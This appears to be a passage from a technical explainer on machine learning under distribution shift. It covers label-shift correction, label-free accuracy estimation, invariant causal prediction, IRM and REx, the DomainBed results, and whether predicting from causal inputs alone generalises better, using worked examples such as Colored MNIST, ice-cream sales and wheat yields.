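Lipton and colleagues tested the method on standard image datasets and found that it estimated the weights more accurately than an earlier method and could handle far more data. They created the shifts themselves by resampling the classes, so label shift held by design. After submitting the paper, they learned that epidemiologists had published a similar estimator in 1966 for interpreting screening tests.

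*Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) refines the idea by deriving more precise estimates from the same data. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) shows that the new p(x,y) can sometimes be recovered even if the inputs within each class have changed too, but only if that change has a restricted form.

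### Why the inputs cannot confirm label shift

The figure of 20% is correct only if p(x|y) stayed the same. The flagged share was 17% when the base rate was 10%, and other changes could also have raised it to 24%. The table compares three explanations, assuming for simplicity that the flag is the only input.

| What changed | Patients with the disease | Flagged patients with the disease | Accuracy of the flag |
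|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (old data) | 10% | 47% | 89% |
| The disease became more common (label shift) | 20% | 67% | 88% |
| More patients of the kind that gets flagged arrived (covariate shift) | 13% | 47% | 85% |
| A new scanner raised the false positive rate to 0.18 | 10% | 33% | 82% |

The last three rows all produce the same unlabelled data. If the scanner was responsible, the correction would double a base-rate estimate that was already right.

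Seeing all of x instead of one flag does not always help. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that we can apply to the blood measurement. Suppose the upper hump grows from half of all patients to 80%. Two changes could produce exactly the same new distribution of x. The disease may have become more common, which would raise p(y=1|x) at x = 0 from 0.5 to 0.8, or the clinic may be attracting more patients with high measurements, which would leave it at 0.5.

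A classifier's error rate can also depend on which kind of shift occurred. One that diagnoses the disease whenever x is above 1 would be wrong for 12.7% of the new patients under label shift and 10.8% under covariate shift. With a threshold of 0, both rates are 2.3% by symmetry, so Garg and colleagues' statement that the two rates differ for every classifier is slightly too strong. But a method that always gave the correct error rate under one kind of shift would be wrong under the other for most classifiers.

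Unlabelled inputs can sometimes rule out label shift. Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the old inputs with the estimated weights and checking whether they match the new inputs. If the two differ by more than chance would explain, something other than p(y) has changed. In the ice-cream seller's case, the estimated ice-cream rate is enough to rule out label shift. In the south, people wear shorts on 70% of days when they buy ice cream and on 32% of days when they don't. In the north they wear shorts on only 17% of days, so the formula gives an ice-cream rate of (0.17 − 0.32)/(0.70 − 0.32), or about −40%, and a rate can't be negative.

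Passing the check proves much less, because the blood measurements would pass it perfectly even if covariate shift were responsible. Lipton and colleagues add that label shift may be a good approximation even when a hidden cause of both x and y keeps it from holding exactly. The case for label shift has to come mainly from knowledge of the setting, for example that an epidemic is under way and the scanners are the same.

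### Estimating accuracy without labels

A more modest goal is to estimate an existing model's accuracy in a new environment, without trying to improve it. If only p(x) has changed, we can reweight the old labelled cases to match the new inputs, then measure the model's accuracy on the reweighted cases. The 85% in the table comes from this calculation. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most methods for estimating performance without labels, like this one, assume that p(y|x) has stayed the same.

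Other methods use the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its chosen class. The simplest estimates accuracy as the average confidence on the new inputs. Neural networks are often overconfident in new environments, so Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on held-out data from the old environment. The method finds the confidence threshold that 90% of those cases exceed, say 0.7. If only 75% of the new inputs exceed 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 75%. The confidence values can be too high or too low, as long as the share of new inputs above the threshold matches the model's accuracy on them.

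They compared this with several alternatives, including one that trains two copies of a model and estimates accuracy from how often they agree. The table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, for some of their tests. All the methods used confidence values recalibrated on old data.

| New data | Average confidence | Agreement of two models | Thresholded confidence |
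|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, collected or drawn differently | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Handwritten or printed digits from other sources | 14.8 | 24.4 | 3.5 |
| Living things, same subtypes as in training | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Non-living things, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

Thresholded confidence was clearly the best of these methods, but its estimates were far off when the new images showed subtypes absent from training, such as unfamiliar breeds within a known class. This can happen even when the shift doesn't look dramatic, since the class names stay the same.

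Interest in medical uses has grown because medical labels are scarce. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, adjust confidence separately for each class, because models' confidence tends to be most misleading for rare classes. They report accurate estimates for natural and medical images under changes such as different scanning equipment. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) only ranks six chest X-ray models at a new hospital. Its best ranking had a correlation of 0.943 with the true one, which means that one pair of neighbouring models was swapped. Ranking models is easier than estimating their accuracy, because an error that affects all six equally doesn't change their order.

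### When these estimates must fail

A method that estimates a model's accuracy in a new environment using only old data, the model and the new inputs must give the same estimate in any two worlds that share all three. If a two-class model is 90% accurate in the new environment in one world, it is 10% accurate in a world with the same old data and inputs but every new label reversed. The estimate must be wrong by at least 40 percentage points in one of these worlds.

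Garg and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond the extreme case of reversing every label. Without assumptions about the classifier, the data determine its accuracy only if they also determine the new p(y|x). Estimating an arbitrary model's accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best model. Every method relies on some assumption about the shift, even if it is unstated.

On Colored MNIST, estimating a model's accuracy from its average confidence can fail badly. A model that has learned the correct training probabilities always follows colour, with 94% confidence when shape and colour agree and 65% when they conflict. In training they agree in 67.5% of images, so its average confidence is 85%, equal to its accuracy. At test they agree in only 30% of images, so its average confidence falls to 74%, while its accuracy falls to 10%. The unlabelled images show that conflicts have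 become much more common, but not that colour now usually indicates the wrong label.

These methods can still work when a spurious correlation changes. Garg and colleagues prove that thresholded confidence gives the correct estimate in a simple setting where a reliable input fully determines the label and a spurious input agrees with the label more or less often than before. The classifier then makes mistakes when the spurious input is misleading and the reliable one is weak, and its confidence is low in those cases. In Colored MNIST, by contrast, shape indicates the wrong label a quarter of the time, and the classifier is most confident when shape and colour indicate the same label, even if that label is wrong. Even in the simple setting, the estimate becomes too high if the reliable input covers a narrower range in the new environment.

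*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) identifies a related weakness in existing methods. They take all their evidence from the model being evaluated, so if the shift has biased its predictions, the estimate will be biased too. The paper adds a second, more general model as a check. This should help when the two models make different mistakes, but the second model has no labels from the new environment either, so the impossibility result still applies to the pair.

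A fairly small number of new labels avoids the problem. For a model that is about 90% accurate, 400 randomly chosen labelled cases give an estimate of accuracy that is usually within 3 percentage points, whatever kind of shift has occurred. More detailed guarantees need more labels. Han and colleagues calculate how many it takes to set a useful threshold for every class when a classifier returns sets of labels. With ten classes, their procedure needs at least 51 labelled cases from each class to be 90% sure that the sets contain the true label at least 90% of the time in every class. For a rare class that makes up 1% of cases, finding 51 examples means labelling about 5,100 cases at random.

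## Finding stable relationships from several environments

Comparing labelled data from several environments can show which relationships have changed so far, which is impossible with data from only one. In Colored MNIST, for example, colour matches the label more often in one training environment than in the other, while shape matches it equally often in both. Ordinary training pools the images and discards this information. Three methods keep the environments separate and use the differences between them to choose a predictor.

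### Invariant causal prediction

If the mechanism of y is the same everywhere, so is the distribution of y given its causal parents. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use this fact in reverse. If the relationship between y and some set of inputs differs between environments, that set can't be the parents of y. Their method, which appeared in a journal in 2016, takes labelled data from two or more environments and has three steps:

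1. For every subset of the inputs, including the empty one, test whether y has the same relationship to that subset in every environment.
2. Discard the subsets that fail.
3. Return the inputs that appear in every remaining subset.

For linear models, a quick version of the test fits one regression to all the data and checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance in each environment.

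Suppose two districts record fertiliser dose, wheat yield and lorry loads, all measured from their averages, with

yield := dose + n

loads := yield + m

where n and m are independent noise with variance 1. The variance of dose is 1 in district A and 4 in district B, and nothing else differs.

| Subset | Best prediction of yield in A | Best prediction of yield in B | Error variance in A and B | Passes? |
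|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2 and 5 | No |
| Dose | dose | dose | 1 and 1 | Yes |
| Loads | 0.67 × loads | 0.83 × loads | 0.67 and 0.83 | No |
| Dose and loads | (dose + loads)/2 | (dose + loads)/2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Yes |

Dose is the only input in both of the subsets that pass, so the method returns dose.

Peters and colleagues prove that if each test wrongly rejects a stable subset at most 5% of the time, the method returns only parents of y with probability at least 95%. This holds however many subsets are tested, because the set of true parents is one of them, and as long as it passes, step 3 removes every input outside it.

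But the method can miss parents. If doses had varied equally in the two districts, the empty subset would also have passed, and the method would have returned no parents. It can find more of them when the environments are more varied. In linear models with normal noise, a separate intervention on each input that moves it away from its usual mean is enough to find all the parents, and the method doesn't need labels showing which input each environment changed.

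The number of subsets doubles with each extra input and reaches about a million for 20 inputs, although one can limit the size of the subsets or first screen out inputs that don't help to predict y. The inputs also have to be plausible causes, which single pixels are not. And because the aim is to find causes, the chosen inputs may not give the best predictions. In the example, a model that also used loads would have half the error in both districts.

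### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) for inputs such as images, where a model has to build its own features. The model has two parts: a representation Φ that turns x into features, and a classifier w that turns the features into a prediction. With R_e for the risk in environment e, the objective is

minimise Σ R_e(w∘Φ)

subject to w being the best classifier on top of Φ in every environment

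where w∘Φ means applying Φ and then w. The output is one model for all environments. A representation that contains only colour fails the condition, because the best prediction from colour differs between environments.

Checking the condition exactly would mean solving a separate optimisation problem in each environment for every candidate Φ. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty, in a version called IRMv1:

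minimise Σ [ R_e(f) + λ × (dR_e(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ]

Here f is the whole model, w is now a single number that multiplies its outputs, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The derivative is zero in an environment if scaling all the outputs slightly up or down would not reduce the risk there.

When trained on the pooled Colored MNIST data, a model that uses only colour learns log odds of 1.73 in favour of the label that matches the colour. The correct log odds are 1.39 in one training environment and 2.20 in the other, so scaling the outputs down would reduce the risk in the first and scaling them up would reduce it in the second. The derivatives of the risk with respect to this scale are about 0.087 and −0.087. For a model that uses only shape, the correct log odds are 1.10 in both environments and the penalty is zero. But the colour model has a lower average training loss, so the shape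 model has the lower IRMv1 objective only if λ is above about 19.

### Risk extrapolation

Risk extrapolation (REx) compares only the size of the error in each environment. Its simplest form, V-REx, takes the same labelled data as IRM and returns the model that solves

minimise Σ R_e + β × variance of R_1, …, R_m

where m is the number of environments and β sets the weight of the penalty.

The colour model's log loss is 0.51 in one training environment and 0.34 in the other, while the shape model's is 0.56 in both. With a large enough β, V-REx selects the shape model even though its loss is higher in both environments. This makes sense if the differences between training environments are likely to grow at test time. The colour model's loss rises by 0.17 for every ten-point fall in the share of images where colour matches the label. At test this share is 10%, so the colour model's loss would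 be 1.72, while the shape model's would still be 0.56.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* proves that equal risks identify the causal mechanism of y under three assumptions:

- x contains every causal parent of y.
- The environments differ only through interventions on x.
- y is equally hard to predict from its parents at every value of x.

The theorem for linear models also requires environments that set each input to three different values, which means 30 interventions for ten inputs. A more general theorem requires equal risks under every possible intervention on x. Data from a handful of hospitals or regions would fall far short of both requirements.

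V-REx can fail badly if the noise in y differs between environments. In the earlier example from Arjovsky and colleagues, x₁ causes y, y causes x₂, and the noise in both x₁ and y has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. With unlimited data and a very large penalty, IRMv1 selects x₁, the cause, while V-REx selects x₂, the effect, because predicting y from x₂ gives the same expected squared error in both environments. In a new environment where the variance is 0.1, the expected squared error is 0.1 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so V-REx does slightly worse than ordinary training, which has an error of 0.88. Invariant causal prediction rejects every subset of the variables, since it requires the noise in y to stay the same.

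The REx paper itself derives this weakness. In one of its simulations with varying noise in y, the average squared error in the weights on non-causal inputs was 19.2 for REx and 0.10 for IRM. REx has the advantage when the environments also differ in p(x). The paper tested versions of Colored MNIST in which the mix of digits or shades varied too, using 340 random combinations of settings for each method. Under some of the stronger shifts, IRM never did better than chance, and V-REx did so in only 2% to 24% of the combinations.

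### When a cause of y is missing

In the two-town example, x includes shorts but not the weather, so it lacks a cause of y that varies between environments. The table shows what each method would return if trained with log loss on unlimited, equal amounts of data from both towns, with a very large penalty for IRMv1 and V-REx.

| | p(ice cream) with shorts | p(ice cream) without shorts |
|---|---|---|
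| Truth in the south | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Truth in the north | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Ordinary training | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Invariant causal prediction | no subset passes | no subset passes |
| IRMv1 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| V-REx | 0.60 | 0.48 |

The failure of invariant causal prediction is easy to notice because the method rejects both possible subsets. The rate of ice-cream buying differs between the towns, both overall and given shorts. IRMv1 and V-REx return models that look normal but predict worse than ordinary training in both towns and barely better than always predicting 0.5. V-REx makes the losses equal by raising both. The IRMv1 penalty is zero because scaling up the outputs would improve predictions on days without shorts and worsen them on days with shorts, and these effects cancel in each town. Smaller penalties would give predictions closer to those of ordinary training.

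A hidden confounder can also make the relationship between an input and the outcome vary across environments when the confounder's own distribution is the same in all of them. In the hospital example, where sicker patients receive higher doses of a helpful drug, suppose that two groups of hospitals have the same distribution of severity, but doctors in one group add more random variation to the doses. The relationship between dose and recovery then differs between the groups, so invariant causal prediction finds no stable subset. IRMv1 with a very large penalty predicts the average score for everyone, regardless of dose.

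V-REx finds the drug's true effect of +1 in this case. If the model predicts a recovery score equal to the dose, its errors come only from severity, so they are equally large in both groups. Given V-REx's other assumptions, having every parent of y in x is therefore sufficient for it to find the causal effect, but not necessary. Peters and colleagues describe a version of their method that works for a similar reason. It looks for coefficients that give the errors the same distribution in every environment, without requiring those errors to be unrelated to the inputs. This search is computationally difficult. Neither method reliably finds the true effect if the distribution of severity also differs between the groups.

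Arjovsky and colleagues also simulated data from linear models with a hidden confounder, using three training environments that differed in their noise levels. IRM estimated the causal weights more accurately than ordinary training or invariant causal prediction.

### How many environments IRM needs

Two environments can be enough to expose a single misleading feature such as colour. If there are several such features, a model may be able to combine them so that their changes cancel.

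Suppose y is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and has two recorded effects, each with noise of variance 1. Their means are y and 2y in one training environment, and 2y and y in the other. The sum of the two effects has mean 3y and variance 2 in both environments, so its relationship to y looks stable. The sum also predicts y correctly 98% of the time, while a truly stable feature with mean y and noise of variance 1 would be right only 84% of the time. IRM would therefore use the sum. In a new environment where the signs of both means were reversed, the sum would be right 2% of the time.

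*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves a general version of this for linear models with normally distributed features. If there are more training environments than unstable features, IRM finds the best predictor that uses only stable features. Otherwise it relies on unstable ones. The original guarantee from Arjovsky and colleagues, also for linear models, requires more environments as the number of inputs grows. Images and text may have thousands of unstable features, and few datasets have that many environments.

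The result is worse for nonlinear models. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that almost minimises the IRM objective and behaves almost exactly like the ideal invariant predictor on the training environments. In sufficiently different environments, it makes the same predictions as an ordinarily trained model in nearly every case. If the relationship between the unstable features and y is reversed there, its accuracy is close to zero. The penalty can't prevent this because it depends only on how the model behaves on training data. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a predictor, but it does mean that a low value of the objective guarantees very little about performance in environments far from the training ones. Similar results hold for REx and several other alternatives to IRM.

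IRMv1 has further problems because its penalty is weaker than the condition it replaces. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) traces them to a single average in each environment, whose terms can cancel out even if the relationship between the model's outputs and y differs between environments, as with the ice-cream predictions of 0.60 and 0.49. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that IRMv1 can miss simple invariances and do worse than ordinary training in new environments, even when it has the exact distributions. The paper also finds that IRMv1 is very sensitive to random variation in the training sample.

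*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) notes that the gap between IRMv1 and the full objective can remain even with infinitely many environments. It also notes that IRMv1 can find the right predictor in the original Colored MNIST settings. Success there is therefore weak evidence that IRMv1 would succeed elsewhere.

### Colored MNIST and DomainBed

The published results on Colored MNIST look impressive.

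| Method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy at test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible using shape alone | 75% | 75% |

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* notes that the IRM and REx scores came from tuning on the test set. V-REx used the settings already chosen for IRM. In real use, there is no labelled data from the new environment for choosing λ or β.

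The REx paper reports that both methods worked best when the penalty increased sharply after about 100 passes through the data. If the penalty is strong before the network has learned useful features, it pushes the network towards a constant prediction. Once the network has memorised the training images, its losses are close to zero in every environment, so the penalty has little effect.

Choosing hyperparameters by their accuracy on held-out images from the training environments doesn't work on Colored MNIST. Colour predicts the label better than shape does in those images, so this method favours models that rely on colour, which fail at test.

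Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of the four authors of IRM, built a test suite called DomainBed to compare methods under equal conditions. They presented it in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), which compares nine algorithms on seven image datasets and treats the rule for choosing settings as part of each method. There are three such rules:

- **Training environments:** hold back some data from each training environment (20%, according to *SAND-mask* (2021)) and choose the settings that do best on it.
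- **Leave one out:** leave out each training environment in turn and choose the settings that do best on the environments left out.
- **Oracle:** choose the settings using data from the test environment.

Ordinary training with carefully tuned settings matched or beat the alternatives overall. The REx paper later ran V-REx on the four datasets that needed the least compute, using the rule based on training environments.

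| Method | Colored MNIST | VLCS (photographs from four collections) | PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | OfficeHome (everyday objects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0% | 77.4% | 85.7% | 67.5% |
| IRM | 51.8% | 78.1% | 84.4% | 66.6% |
| V-REx | 52.1% | 77.9% | 85.8% | 66.7% |

ERM scores higher than 17.1% on Colored MNIST here because DomainBed averages over three tests, each with a different environment held out. When the environment with the reversed colours is one of the two used for training, colour hardly predicts the label in the pooled data, and the most accurate rule is to follow shape. An ideal ERM model would therefore score 75% on two of the tests and 10% on the one that holds out the reversed colours, an average of about 53%. A model that always followed shape would score 75%. IRM and V-REx both scored about 52%, so their advantage over ERM disappeared once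 the settings were chosen without test data.

The selection rule also mattered more than the choice between these methods. ERM's score on Colored MNIST was 34.2% with the leave-one-out rule, 52.0% with the rule based on training environments and 58.5% with the oracle.

### Shortcuts in text

Grunenwald and colleagues give the strongest recent evidence in favour of IRM. They tested whether it could reject shortcuts that arise in three ways:

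- **Effect of the label:** inserted marker words depend on the label, as in the experiment described earlier.
- **Hidden confounder:** a hidden variable changes some of the labels and also determines which marker words appear. The words misreport it 1% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other.
- **Selection:** the researchers mostly keep texts in which an existing feature, such as length or star rating, matches the label.

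In the test data, each shortcut always indicated the wrong label. The tasks were to predict whether readers found an Amazon book review helpful, which of four topics a news article was about, and whether a film description was of a thriller or a romance. ERM and IRM both trained only a linear layer on frozen features from the same small language model, DistilBERT, so any difference between them came from the objective. The table shows test accuracy for ERM and then IRM.

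| Source of the shortcut | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the label | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Hidden confounder | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM was better in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data like the training data, it was worse in all nine, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. If the only possibilities were no shift and a complete reversal, IRM would have higher expected accuracy whenever the chance of a reversal was above a threshold, which ranges from 4% to 36% depending on the task and shortcut.

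IRM's advantage over ERM grew as the shortcut's strength differed more between the two training environments. When the shortcut was equally strong in both, IRM behaved like ERM because it could not detect that the shortcut was unstable. Adding more label noise had little effect on IRM but did affect ERM.

These results have the same weakness as the original Colored MNIST scores, because λ was chosen using accuracy in the reversed environment. Most of the values tried gave similar results, but in one test on news topics, raising λ from 100 to 125 reduced accuracy from 79.7% to 61.2%. The evidence on hidden confounders is also inconsistent. In an appendix table covering more label-noise levels, ERM did better than every version of IRM in all 12 confounding comparisons, although the accompanying text states that IRM consistently did better.

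The researchers then tried IRM on less artificial shortcuts. In one test, on online biographies, the person's gender matched the usual gender of their profession in 99% of biographies in one training environment and 80% in the other. IRM raised average accuracy across ten pairs of professions from 43.4% to 78.8%. Accuracy rose for every pair, but for attorneys and paralegals it reached only 47.1%, still slightly worse than guessing.

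In film reviews, they replaced some actors' names so that Morgan Freeman usually indicated a positive review and Adam Sandler a negative one. With the penalty weight λ at 100, accuracy when the name was misleading rose from 57.4% to 67.1%, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 75.9% to 71.6%. The penalty overcorrected on positive reviews, where inserting Adam Sandler's name made the model more accurate. With λ at 10, the penalty slightly improved overall accuracy but left most of the model's dependence on names in place.

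Shortcuts like these suit IRM because the researchers made them vary between environments while keeping the rest of the task the same. There is one main unstable feature and two training environments, the case where the linear theory is most favourable. Training only a linear layer also reduces the risk of the nonlinear predictors that Rosenfeld and colleagues warn about. Finally, the classes are equally common in every environment. If their proportions changed, as the share of flu patients did in the clinic's epidemic, even a good predictor based on effects of y would need to change, and IRM would penalise it.

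The confounding test is also favourable because only the link between the hidden variable and the marker words changes, while the hidden variable is equally common in every environment. Grunenwald and colleagues acknowledge that a change in the hidden variable's frequency could also alter the best predictor, as it does in the two towns.

Natural environments usually differ in many ways at once, and may not differ in the shortcut that matters. The paper cites an earlier study of models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. In that study, IRM helped little when the environments were ordinary genres of text, and more when researchers built environments that differed in a known bias. On WILDS, a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts, IRM had no consistent advantage over ordinary training.

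## Whether to predict from causes only

One way to deal with unstable correlations is to give a model only the causes of y. If x contains every causal parent of y and the mechanism of y is fixed, p(y|x) stays the same in new environments, and no other predictor has a better worst case when everything else can change without limit. Unlike IRM and REx, this policy doesn't need data from several environments, because someone who knows the subject can choose the inputs in advance and leave out shortcuts that could mislead the model.

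The drawback is that the model loses whatever the other inputs would have told it about y.

### A test on sixteen tasks

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the policy on 16 classification tasks with tabular data, such as predicting who has diabetes, who is unemployed and who votes. Each dataset has natural environments, and the models had to make predictions in environments that supplied none of their training data. Using published research and advice from a medical practitioner, Nastl and Hardt sorted the inputs into overlapping groups:

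- **Causal:** the input almost certainly affects the outcome, and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the input.
- **Arguably causal:** all the causal inputs, plus those that affect the outcome but that the outcome may affect in return, and those that plausibly but not certainly affect the outcome.
- **Anticausal:** the outcome almost certainly affects the input, and it is hard to argue the reverse.

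For diabetes, the causal inputs include education, sex and past smoking. Diet and obesity are only arguably causal, because people with diabetes have a reason to eat differently and insulin treatment can make them gain weight. High blood pressure and heart disease are anticausal, since diabetes raises the risk of both.

They trained about 42,000 models with many methods and chose settings using only data from the training environments. The results below allow for sampling error.

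| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Models with all inputs were the most accurate, in both training and new environments | 16 of 16 |
| Models with arguably causal inputs did at least as well as those with causal inputs, in both | 16 of 16 |
| Accuracy fell significantly less in new environments with all inputs than with causal inputs | 7 of 16 |
| Models with causal inputs did little more than predict the most common outcome | 7 of 16 |
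| Adding anticausal inputs to the causal ones improved accuracy in new environments | 5 of 5 |

The last result surprised Nastl and Hardt because models that used only anticausal inputs did no better than a constant guess in the training environments, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in new environments.

Methods designed to find stable relationships did not help either. On the eight tasks with enough training environments, IRM, REx and three similar methods never outperformed ordinary models with arguably causal inputs. Invariant causal prediction found causal parents in only one of six tasks. An older algorithm for discovering causes found some in four of 14 tasks, but one cause it gave for unemployment was the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year, which is more likely a result.

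These findings are strong evidence against using only well-established causes in data like these. They are weaker evidence about causality itself, because the sets of inputs differ so much in size. Only five of 7,491 inputs counted as causal for the length of a stay in intensive care, and only four of 25 for diabetes. A model with five inputs may do badly because it has so little information. One could separate the effect of the number of inputs from the effect of their being causal by comparing the causal inputs with equally small sets of non-causal ones. Nastl and Hardt tried 500 random sets of inputs for each task, but they compared these with the full set.

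A few of those random sets beat the full set in one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. These sets all left out the skill that the question tested, such as rounding, even though it is clearly a cause of the outcome. Nastl and Hardt could not explain this result.

The fall in accuracy is more informative about stability, but it can also reflect a change in how common the outcomes are. If a model always predicts the most common outcome, its accuracy rises and falls with how common that outcome is, whatever its inputs are. The model using causal inputs had the smallest fall in accuracy in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, and there it was predicting the most common outcome.

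Nastl and Hardt stress that their results don't contradict the theory. The theory assumes that the inputs include every causal parent and that the mechanism of y is the same everywhere. Nastl and Hardt think neither assumption is likely to hold in data of this kind. Social scientists would not expect the second to hold in general. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California.

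They also suggest a reason why using every input works so well. They write that if each environment is a positive reweighting of every other, the most accurate classifier in one is the most accurate in all. This is true if the weights depend only on the inputs, which is covariate shift, but it need not hold if the weights also depend on the outcome. In the ice-cream example, the northern town is a reweighting of the southern one, since the same combinations of shorts and ice cream occur in both. Yet the probability that a person in shorts buys an ice cream is 0.54 in the south and 0.34 in the north, so the most accurate prediction for that person differs between the towns.

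### Whether the benchmarks test the right thing

Another possible explanation is that the shifts in these datasets were too mild for using only causal inputs to help. In the earlier model with a cause x and an effect z of the outcome y, using z reduced the error unless the link between z and y changed a great deal. On a benchmark without such large changes, using z would therefore always give a lower error. In Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, too, causal inputs did best only after a strong shift.

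Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks can't test whether a method protects against shifts that make spurious correlations harmful, because they don't include such shifts. Their evidence is "accuracy on the line", the common finding that models with higher accuracy in the training environments also have higher accuracy in new ones. We wouldn't expect this pattern if the more accurate models relied on spurious correlations that broke in the new environments.

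An earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives a condition under which a dataset is a fair test of causal features. The correlations between non-causal features and the outcome must reverse in the new environment, or become weak enough relative to the noise. Colored MNIST meets this condition because the correlation between colour and label reverses. On datasets that meet it, accuracy in the old environment does not have a strong positive correlation with accuracy in the new one across models.

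An average score can also hide failures within a benchmark. Suppose 80% of the test images show cows in pastures and 20% show cows on beaches.

| | Pastures | Beaches | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that relies more on the background | 95% | 30% | 82% |
| Model that relies less on the background | 90% | 45% | 81% |

The first model looks slightly better overall, but it is much worse on beaches. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks for such groups and found coherent subsets of the test images in which accuracy on the line did not hold, though it held for the benchmark as a whole.

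*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies to Nastl and Hardt using their plots of how each input's relationship to the outcome changed. It calls the rule of using only causal inputs a naive reading of causal theory and argues that their results only appear to contradict that theory.

These criticisms limit what the benchmarks can show about severe shifts, but the results are still relevant. The 16 tasks use real differences between states, hospitals and groups of people. If such differences rarely reverse a correlation, a forecaster who faces similar ones should use the extra inputs. Nastl and Hardt argue that supporters of causal methods now need to produce real datasets where those methods predict better. They suggest predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital and predicting deaths in hospital after a change in the clinical information system as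 two candidates.

### Inputs that stand in for a missing cause

Extra inputs can help when shifts are mild, and also when the recorded causes are incomplete. A non-causal input may then be a proxy for a missing cause, meaning that it carries information about that cause. Zuo and Wang study a simple model of this, which we can apply to wheat.

Suppose yield depends on the dose of fertiliser, which an agency records, and on the natural fertility of the soil, which it doesn't. The agency also counts earthworms. Worms do well in fertile soil and badly where farmers use a lot of fertiliser, but in this example they have no effect on the wheat. With every variable measured from its average,

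yield := fertility + dose + n

worms := fertility − dose + m

where fertility, dose and the noise terms n and m are independent and normal with variance 1. Dose is the only recorded cause of yield.

The best prediction from dose alone is simply the dose. Its error is fertility + n, so the expected squared error is 2.

The worm count can improve on this. Adding the dose to it gives fertility + m, which is a noisy measurement of fertility. Since fertility and m have the same variance, the best guess of fertility is half of this measurement, and the best prediction of yield is

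dose + (worms + dose)/2 = 1.5 × dose + 0.5 × worms

The error is now fertility/2 − m/2 + n, and its expected square is 1/4 + 1/4 + 1 = 1.5. The coefficient on dose is 1.5, although the true effect of dose is 1, because the model also uses dose to correct the worm count.

Suppose the agency uses both predictors in other districts. If the average fertility is higher by δ, the first predictor is too low by δ and the second by only δ/2, so their expected squared errors are 2 + δ² and 1.5 + δ²/4. If the worm count is instead less accurate, with extra noise of variance v, the first predictor's error stays at 2 and the second's becomes 1.5 + v/4, which is larger than 2 when v is above 2.

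| What differs in the new district | Error using dose | Error using dose and worms |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1.5 |
| Doses vary more | 2 | 1.5 |
| Average fertility is higher by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Worm counts have extra noise of variance 1 | 2 | 1.75 |
| Worm counts have extra noise of variance 4 | 2 | 2.5 |

The third row shows the weakness in the case for causal inputs. When the distribution of fertility changes, p(yield | dose) changes too, so by using only dose the agency gives up some accuracy without getting stability in return. Using only dose helps only if the link between worms and fertility is much less reliable than the distribution of fertility.

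Ordinary training also adjusts to an unreliable proxy if the training data show that it is unreliable. The weight that least squares gives to the worm count is

variance of fertility / (variance of fertility + average noise variance of the count)

which is 1/2 above. If half the training districts had extra counting noise of variance 4, the weight would be 1/4. The error without extra noise would then be 1.625 instead of 1.5, but the worm count would do harm only if v were above 6.

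More proxies bring the model closer to one that has the missing cause. With k separate measurements of fertility, each with independent noise of variance 1, the expected squared error after a change of δ in average fertility is

1 + 1/(k + 1) + δ²/(k + 1)²

For δ = 2, this error is 6 with no measurements, 2.5 with one, 1.5 with three and 1.14 with nine. Recording fertility itself would give an error of 1. The benefit depends on the noise being independent across measurements, since a single fault could spoil them all.

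### Choosing inputs from unlabelled data

No fixed set of inputs is best in every row of the table above, but the agency may be able to tell which row applies before it has any yields. The variance of the worm count exceeds the variance of dose by 2 + v, and the agency can calculate this difference from unlabelled records. If fertility has not changed, the agency should stop using the worm count when the difference is above 4.

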